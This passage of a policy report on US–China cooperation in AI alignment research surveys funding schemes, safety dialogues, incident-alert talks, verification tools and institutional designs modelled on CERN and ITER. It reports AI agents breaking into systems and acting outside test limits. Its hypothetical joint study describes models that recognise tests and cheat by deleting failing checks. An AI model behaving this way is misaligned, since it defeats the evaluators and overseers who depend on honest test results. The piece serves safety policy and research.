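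Other results stay inside one government. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis by the US-based Asia Society, gives two examples. Since April 2024, the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluation reports while the administration implemented a new executive order.

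### Shared money and shared papers

Countries can fund research together without exchanging anything sensitive. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. The project's partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, which brought the fund to £27 million. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries, on subjects ranging from interpretability to economics and the theory of computation. Individual grants can be up to £1 million.

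The Alignment Project's first grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge the results. A grant does not give researchers access to the backers' closed models, and they would have to negotiate that access separately. The project counts only partly as joint research because a team can win a grant without working with anyone abroad.

American and Chinese academics often write papers together. Stanford University's annual AI Index found about four times as many US–China AI collaborations in 2021 as in 2010. The 2021 total was two and a half times that of the next pair of countries, Britain and China. But US–China collaborations grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021.

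More recent figures come from *Wired* magazine, which examined 5,290 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 141 (2.7%) had authors from both American and Chinese institutions. The year before, 134 of 4,497 papers (3.0%) did. The share is small, but the two governments have not announced any joint tests or papers.

These counts cover all AI research, of which safety is only a small part. They also classify authors by institution, not nationality, so a paper can qualify because one visiting student lists a Chinese university as an address, and a Chinese citizen working in California counts as American. Still, the figures show that academics routinely cooperate across borders and do not depend on official talks to do so. They do need to feel safe taking part, and Jia's study of American scientists with Chinese collaborators suggests that government suspicion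 can quickly make them feel unsafe.

### Agreeing on the evidence

The International AI Safety Report has the widest official support of these efforts. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, which came out in February 2026. They review published research on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but they do not recommend policies. According to *Time*, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, although it had backed the first.

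The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, which they would need before agreeing on anything more ambitious. It contains no new experiments, and it cannot cover what companies and governments keep private.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are smaller and less official. They bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days, and the first four meetings took place between October 2023 and July 2025. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. At a later meeting in Shanghai, they called on developers to show that their systems remain under human control. These statements are not binding, and the meetings have probably been most useful for creating personal contacts like those that helped Washington and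 Moscow cooperate on nuclear safety.

The Singapore Consensus also involves companies. The first edition followed a meeting in April 2025. The second, published in July 2026 after a two-day meeting that May, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft on the American side, and from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group on the Chinese side. People from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed too. The published list includes nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or CAISI.

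The contributors sorted safety research into four areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. In 2025, the fourth was part of the other three. The contributors made it a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

They also agreed on fairly specific priorities. Several concern problems that outside evaluators already face, such as testing a model that detects it is being tested. Developers now use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, so the contributors want ways to check the supervising systems. For open-weight models, they want safeguards that survive retraining. At present, the hardest safeguard to undo is filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The priorities also include hardware that would let a company or state prove that it is keeping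 a commitment without revealing trade secrets.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The report compares official guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union with what leading developers do. This comparison is probably the most immediately useful part, since competitors rarely explain their working practices to one another.

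The contributors call research on managing AI risks an area of mutual interest, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for orders. But they make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could cover many training methods. The organisers circulated a draft, collected comments and kept the points on which researchers broadly agreed, so they may have left out the most contentious questions.

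The Singapore Consensus sets research priorities, but it involves no joint experiments and does not commit any company or government to pay for the work. It is useful to a joint programme mainly because American and Chinese researchers have already agreed on these priorities, and the programme could choose its first projects from them.

### The official talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society thinks this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it without technical experts or authority over AI models.

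At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to reopen the US-China AI talks. Beijing announced this as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no statement of its own. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details by July.

Several incidents that summer made the talks more urgent. The best known was the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists others: Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three organisations, and models from Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. Both countries therefore had recent examples involving their own companies' systems.

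On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later described this as the first AI dialogue and said it had taken place within the two countries' trade negotiations. This arrangement gives AI the attention of powerful officials, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

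Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

Neither government has said much about how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

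These details matter because earlier hotlines have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Lim and Kok (2026) also note in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the plan does not involve private companies. This omission is serious because a company will often be the first to know that its model has escaped from a test. Unless the company has to tell its own government quickly, the government will have nothing to pass on.

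The proposal is stronger for being modest. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries only to acknowledge that they share some vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. It also discloses very little, judged by the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues proposed, and it resembles the nontechnical cooperation that RAND recommended.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the official talks have come to research.

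Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither account mentions an exchange of testing methods. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

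### What each side suspects

US officials worry about technology leaking to China, especially about the copying of American models. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The six include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

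In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

China called the September accusation "groundless". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one of several factors.

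The worry about copying is reasonable, but it applies to some kinds of cooperation more than others. An incident alert or a list of research priorities contains nothing to distil. An outside evaluator, however, may need to ask a closed model many thousands of questions and read its raw chain of thought, which is the same access someone would need to copy it. Evaluators usually work on the developer's machines already, and a joint programme could also limit what they take away. Cancelling the talks would not stop distillation, since the copying was done through fraudulent customer accounts, according to Anthropic.

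Beijing suspects that talk of safety is a way of holding China back. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should also slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

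This suspicion has some basis. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. American arguments for dialogue may not reassure Beijing either. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in China, told an audience in July that talks help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities, and she mentioned exploiting them.

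But the summer's incidents were real, and most involved American models, so safety is not just a pretext. Amodei was also asking American companies, including his own, to slow down, and the proposed alert system would not limit what Chinese developers can build. The containment argument is much stronger against a proposal that would freeze the current ranking, such as a worldwide limit on computing power, than against shared tests or alerts. China's draft export controls suggest that it also sees no contradiction between discussing AI safety and protecting its technology.

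Even with more trust, the US and Chinese governments would have trouble deciding whom to send. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. Within the US government, CAISI has the most experience testing advanced models, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In Beijing, several bodies, including CnAISDA, have an interest in AI safety, but none has clear authority to evaluate the most capable models.

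Asia Society suggests that biological and nuclear misuse might be a good early subject, since neither government wants such knowledge to spread to others. Hacking would be harder to discuss while the two countries accuse each other of it.

The safety institutes' multilingual exercise would be an easier template for a first joint experiment. Testers in each country could put the same public questions to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and compare their scores. Neither side would have to reveal a secret, and both would learn whether they can agree on a measurement.

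## Designing an institution for joint alignment research

A joint research programme that lasts for years needs an institution to hold the money, choose the next project, settle arguments about publication and take over the work if a government pulls out. A single shared test of an open-weight model hardly needs one, because a few people in each country could arrange it by email.

Most proposals are versions of five designs:

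- an open centre that sticks to low-risk subjects and publishes everything
- a secure laboratory that allied countries share
- national programmes that work in parallel and exchange test methods
- foreign researchers with agreed accreditation who work inside AI developers
- a joint programme to build verification tools

The table compares them using judgments based on how similar arrangements have worked, and the times are rough guesses.

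| Design | Who can check the results | Exposure to theft and misuse | Who can join | After a political break | Time to first results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open centre | Anyone with enough computing power | Low | Any country | Published work stays usable | One to two years |
| Allied laboratory | Cleared staff from member countries | Tight security, but a big prize for spies | Allies only | Survives a quarrel with China, but perhaps not one with its leading member | Several years |
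| Parallel programmes | Each country checks its own work, and others can rerun the shared tests | Low | Any country | Each programme carries on alone | Months |
| Accredited foreign researchers | The researchers, and people who trust them | High | Anyone the host government will admit | Access can end the same day | Months for allies, much longer for rivals |
| Joint verification tools | Anyone can attack a published design | Low to moderate | Any country, but most useful between rivals | Designs survive, but trust in installed devices may not | Prototypes exist, full systems are years away |

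The allied laboratory and accredited researcher designs would let researchers study closed models directly, but fewer people could check the results than under any other design.

### The open centre and "CERN for AI"

People who call for a "CERN for AI" want quite different things. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that the project could be a general AI laboratory, a centre for socially useful AI or one for AI safety. It could also train the most capable models itself.

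The newest example is the European Future AI Initiative, which seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes a non-profit laboratory "based on open science", with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including the chip company AMD, have committed €800 million of this over five years. Governments plan to add 100 million hours of AI chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

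Its founders mainly want to keep talented researchers in Europe and produce new companies. These goals may be hard to combine with open science. A government that pays for a laboratory to strengthen its own technology will be tempted to stop sharing the work when a result looks valuable, as the United States did with new methods of enriching uranium.

A centre for low-risk alignment research would face less temptation and cost much less than one doing riskier research. It could use open-weight models to build interpretability tools, study test methods and write reporting standards. Like CERN, it would have few secrets to protect.

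The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling models, because neither gains a lasting advantage by keeping it secret. It adds that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China did not, since Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people download worldwide.

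This argument works well for methods of detecting deception, but less well for training methods that also make models more appealing to customers, as RLHF did. An open centre should leave work on those methods to a body that can delay publishing results for a few months.

The centre's main weakness is that it could not examine closed models.

### Belfield's case for an allied laboratory

Belfield thinks CERN is the wrong model for a project that trains frontier AI, the most capable systems. CERN, ITER and the International Space Station brought rivals together, but their work had few military uses, whereas frontier AI has many and spies would try to steal the model weights. He concludes that a joint US–China project is "neither feasible nor desirable".

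Belfield's alternative resembles the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The United States led it, Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and allies joined in three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how early it got its aircraft. Belfield's AI project would combine the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Allies could share the cost, which he expects to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and they control things the United States needs, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

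He compares the allied project with a private one and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he admits that the F-35 programme became notorious for delays and overspending.

Belfield's objection to working with China is persuasive for any laboratory that would hold closed weights. But he is objecting to a project that trains frontier models, and much alignment research needs only open-weight models. His argument therefore does not rule out the open centre or parallel programmes.

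An allied laboratory might also make China's government more anxious. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race could provoke a war or end with humans losing control of AI, whoever was ahead. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. Belfield expects an allied project to ease tensions, because a clear lead would reduce the pressure to hurry and several governments could signal peaceful intentions more credibly than one. But Chinese officials could not verify those intentions and might well prepare for the worst.

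Alliances can also break. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and had to find new suppliers for roughly 900 parts.

A smaller allied laboratory makes more sense for alignment. Its staff would run weapons-related tests and examine closed models lent by companies, much as the British and American institutes did together in 2024. It would not train frontier models. Few people could check its findings, but otherwise a single government or company usually keeps this material to itself.

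### "AI safety in parallel"

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, starts from what the two governments might accept now and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. They would tell each other about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, through official talks or, for less sensitive subjects, meetings of experts. A binding agreement would be welcome but not necessary.

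Sheehan does not ask either side to trust the other's promises. An American official can't rely on a statement that China takes a risk "very seriously", but after a few hours of technical questions can usually tell whether the Chinese experts have thought hard about it. This is useful because leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will probably assume there are none.

In his account, the two countries can also learn from each other. American researchers have worked on frontier safety for longer, while Chinese regulators have four years' experience of registering and testing models. He warns against offering looser chip controls in exchange for safety measures, because a government that acts only to win a concession is unlikely to carry out the measures properly.

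The difficulty is deciding what to share. Sheehan says that a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. These numbers are illustrative, since there is no agreed scale for safety. A programme can measure the change in general capability, but the partners would still have to argue about the safety benefit.

Parallel work can start quickly, and if talks collapse, both countries still have their programmes. But it provides the weakest checks, because an expert who understands a risk may work for a government that ignores it. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough if the technology develops in a dangerous direction.

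*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, suggests a coordinating group with specialist subgroups that include both company representatives and technical officials. This would bring in the companies, which September's alert channel leaves out.

### Foreign researchers inside developers

METR's staff at Anthropic can see much more than any visitor to an open centre, but an international programme would also need evaluators nominated by other countries.

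China has shown some interest in outside checks, at least of American companies. According to the Center for American Progress, its state broadcaster asked in a post before the September talks whether the United States should first subject companies such as Anthropic to third-party audits. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, so developers will have to admit some outsiders anyway.

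A joint programme could model its accreditation on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which proposes inspectors and lets the host country reject individuals. This right is reasonable, since a host may suspect that someone is a spy, but a host can abuse it. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. A joint programme would need a limit on rejections and a rule that work stops, with a public announcement, when a host exceeds that limit.

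Theft is the main risk, since an evaluator could steal a valuable idea just by remembering it. Sending a Chinese scientist into an American company could also require an export licence, and sending an American into a Chinese company could be just as difficult. Third countries could provide the first evaluators. Beijing might nominate a Singaporean or Brazilian scientist whom it trusted and Washington could tolerate, just as Artsimovich invited a British team because the doubters at Princeton would believe it.

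### Building the checking tools together

Rivals might find it easier to build an inspection device together than to admit each other's inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) explores this possibility. The nonprofit Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November, and the writers include Chinese and Western scholars. The paper argues that governments should turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and it discusses three complementary approaches.

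Roughly speaking, oversight-based verification relies on people, such as auditors who visit a company and interview its staff. Proof-based verification relies on mathematics, such as a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a reply. Infrastructure-based verification uses the chips and data centres themselves, perhaps with a device that reports how much computing they do. Combining them helps because each has a different weakness. A company can mislead an auditor or tamper with a device, and a proof covers only the computation someone chose to prove.

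Shih and colleagues stress that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, including with officials and industry. Some pilots have started. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its trial of a system that monitors the network traffic of a rack of AI chips and repeats some of the computation to see whether the results match. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

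Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification devices against a government-funded team of attackers. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures. A joint programme should copy this rule, because a partner that suspects a hidden flaw in a device will want its own people to choose how to attack it.

This kind of checking has support in China and at the United Nations. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for replicable third-party tests and records that reveal tampering. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules all rely partly on developers' self-reporting, which it says does not replace external checks.

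More ambitious agreements would depend on such tools. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and ban some research. Its members would track AI chips to make sure nobody cheated. Harack and colleagues expect some of the equipment to take years of serious effort to develop, so it will not be ready in time if diplomats wait to fund it until they want a treaty.

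However, the tools could check only narrow claims. Amodo gives three examples: that certain chips are only running models and not training them, that a company is using the model that passed its tests, and that training follows an agreed plan. All three could be true of a model that deceives people, if the tests were poor. Somebody still has to do the alignment research needed to make the tests reliable.

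### ITER: rivals who build one machine

ITER is the best-tested design for rivals building something together. The idea came from the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. Its members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, which represents the European Union. They signed the founding agreement in November 2006, and the text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

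Members of the ITER fusion project contribute mostly in kind: each government has its own industry make parts of the machine and ships them to the site in France. Politicians like this because the money stays at home, and every member learns how to build the parts it supplies. Russia reportedly gained a domestic superconductor industry this way (Sputnik, *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位*, 2026). Spreading know-how like this is a benefit in fusion, but in AI it would worry governments that want to stop a rival from catching up.

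The ITER agreement requires equal treatment of all members in sharing information and intellectual property. ITER must publish its scientific results or make them widely available after a "reasonable period" to allow for patent applications. Members may use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to anyone who would use it for weapons. No member has to transfer anything that its own export laws forbid. The United States and China could hardly have signed without this last rule, but it also lets each of them lawfully withhold what the other members need.

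Russia remained a full member of ITER after it invaded Ukraine. None of the ITER agreement's 29 articles provides for expelling a member, and the other members would struggle to replace what Russia makes. Alain Bécoulet, an ITER deputy director-general, said in St Petersburg in December 2026 that the project was impossible without Russia, which supplies more than 9% of it by cost, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He was speaking to a Russian news agency at a Russian event, but few people doubt that ITER depends on Russia. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes this dependence as a dilemma for Brussels, now that fusion has become a strategic priority for the EU.

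The agreement also makes leaving costly. A member other than Euratom can withdraw only after ten years and still owes its full share of construction costs. The United States had left an earlier stage of the project in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003, so the other members had reason to want such a rule.

ITER has lasted, but it is many years late. In 2006 the partners hoped to produce first plasma in about 2016. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will start in 2034 and the machine will begin fusing deuterium and tritium in 2039. The pandemic and faulty parts caused some of the delay. The faulty parts included sections of the reactor vessel whose edges did not match well enough to weld. Building parts of one machine on three continents makes such problems more likely. The governing council must also agree unanimously on the total budget, the director-general and any new member.

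A joint alignment programme could adopt much of ITER's legal text, especially the rules on peaceful use and equal access to results. It should not make members depend on each other for physical components, as ITER does. ITER survives partly because nobody else can make Russia's components, but alignment researchers can keep a complete copy of their code and data in every member country, so no partner needs to be irreplaceable. The programme would also have to run experiments sooner than ITER, because alignment researchers can't wait 28 years for one.

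The most practical start would be for parallel national programmes to carry out one study together and publish it as an open centre would. A separate project could build verification tools, and an allied laboratory could handle weapons-related tests. Developers could admit accredited foreigners later, if the first studies went well. This arrangement is untidy, but a failure in one part would not stop the others.

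### One study from start to finish

Suppose government institutes in the United States, China, Britain and Singapore agree to find out whether models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. No such agreement exists, and the terms below are only one reasonable version.

| Subject | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Limits | Only open-weight models in the joint study. No weapons, hacking or military tasks, and no work on making models more capable |
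| Members | One vote for each institute. All four must agree to change the subject or admit a member |
| Public data | The method, the code, the overall results, and every test task within 12 months of its first use |
| Restricted data | Tasks still in use, and details that reviewers have asked authors to delay |
| Review deadline | 30 days, after which silence counts as approval. An objection must name the passage, the harm and an end date within 90 days |
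| Replication | A second team from the two institutes that did not lead |
| Exit | 60 days' notice, but access to restricted data ends at once |
| Duration | Two years, renewable |

The American and Singaporean institutes lead and write 1,000 tasks, each in an artificial and a realistic version. In one task, a model has to repair a program and could cheat by deleting the check that the program keeps failing. The artificial version has an invented company and a suspiciously convenient file, while the realistic version comes from a real software project. The Chinese and British institutes write another 1,000 tasks, and neither team sees the other's. Both teams publish a hash of their tasks and their analysis plan before they begin.

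Each team tests both a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an American model, Amazon's Ergo, and neither government has to reveal any secrets.

Suppose the lead team finds that Kimi cheats in 50 of the 1,000 realistic tasks and 20 of the artificial ones. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a thousand studies. But the artificial tasks might offer fewer chances to cheat, so the gap doesn't show that Kimi recognised them as tests. Because the researchers have the weights, they can weaken the internal signals linked to recognising a test and run the artificial tasks again. If Kimi then cheats in 45 of them, the most likely explanation for the original gap is that Kimi had recognised the artificial tasks as tests.

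The teams reveal their results on the same day. If the true rates are 5% and 2%, a second team with 1,000 tasks also has about a 95% chance of finding a clear gap, so failing to find one would be a serious warning. Suppose the second team confirms the gap for Ergo but not for Kimi. Language is one possible cause, because that team wrote half of its tasks in Chinese. The teams then run each other's tasks. They publish both results even if they can't explain the difference, since waiting for everyone to agree could mean never publishing.

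During the review, a British reviewer objects to a table of the phrases that most often make the models suspicious, because a developer could use it to train a model to spot tests. The reviewer asks for a 60-day delay so that evaluators elsewhere can rewrite their tests first, and the authors agree. The reviewers cannot forbid publication, so the American scientists should keep the exemption for fundamental research.

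After that, each country's institute asks the country's developers to let it run the test on their closed models. The partners would work in parallel at this stage and exchange only the cheating rates and the number of times a model mentioned being tested. To make the figures more credible, a developer could run an agreed program on its private transcripts and prove that the result came from that program and that data. Lawfare describes such techniques as a way for China and the United States to check a treaty without giving up secrets. British or Singaporean researchers could also rerun a random sample on site. If developers refuse both, the partners should say so in the report.

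In the second year, a quarrel over tariffs leads the American government to withdraw its institute. Singapore takes over the analysis, as agreed beforehand. Every institute already holds a full copy of the data. The remaining three assume that the Americans have kept the restricted tasks, so they publish them all and write new ones. American scientists can still repeat the finished work at home, though officials in Washington will probably pay less attention to the other three's later findings.

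The other three members can also vote to expel an institute, but only for breaches listed in the agreement, such as giving live tasks to a developer. A government that wants to punish another for a war or a coup would itself have to leave the programme.

### Signs that the programme is failing

Every two years, ITER's council appoints an independent assessor with access to all staff, books and records. In a 2013 report, the assessor severely criticised the project's management and recommended replacing the director-general sooner than planned. A new one took over in 2015. An alignment programme moves faster, so it should have an assessor every year, from outside the four countries, and the members should be required to publish the assessor's report.

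The assessor should look for these signs:

- Reviewers redact a larger share of each report than they did a year earlier, or ask for the full 90 days as a matter of routine.
- Second teams fail to reproduce results, or the members stop funding second teams because they are in a hurry.
- New models behave much better on the restricted tasks than on fresh ones of the same kind, which suggests that somebody has leaked the tasks.
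- Every finding suits the governments that paid for it. Four institutes that test Chinese and American models for two years should embarrass someone.
- Members propose only subjects on which nobody disagrees.
- Scientists leave and diplomats take their seats, or an institute stops sending anyone.

One bad sign may mean little, because a single study might contain an unusual amount of sensitive detail and some honest results don't replicate. The members should agree in advance what would make them stop, for example two unreplicated studies in a row or the loss of both the Chinese and the American institutes. If that point were reached, they would have a month to vote to continue. Otherwise the programme would publish its remaining data and close. CERN's fusion study group had no such rule, and it kept meeting for five years after giving its advice.
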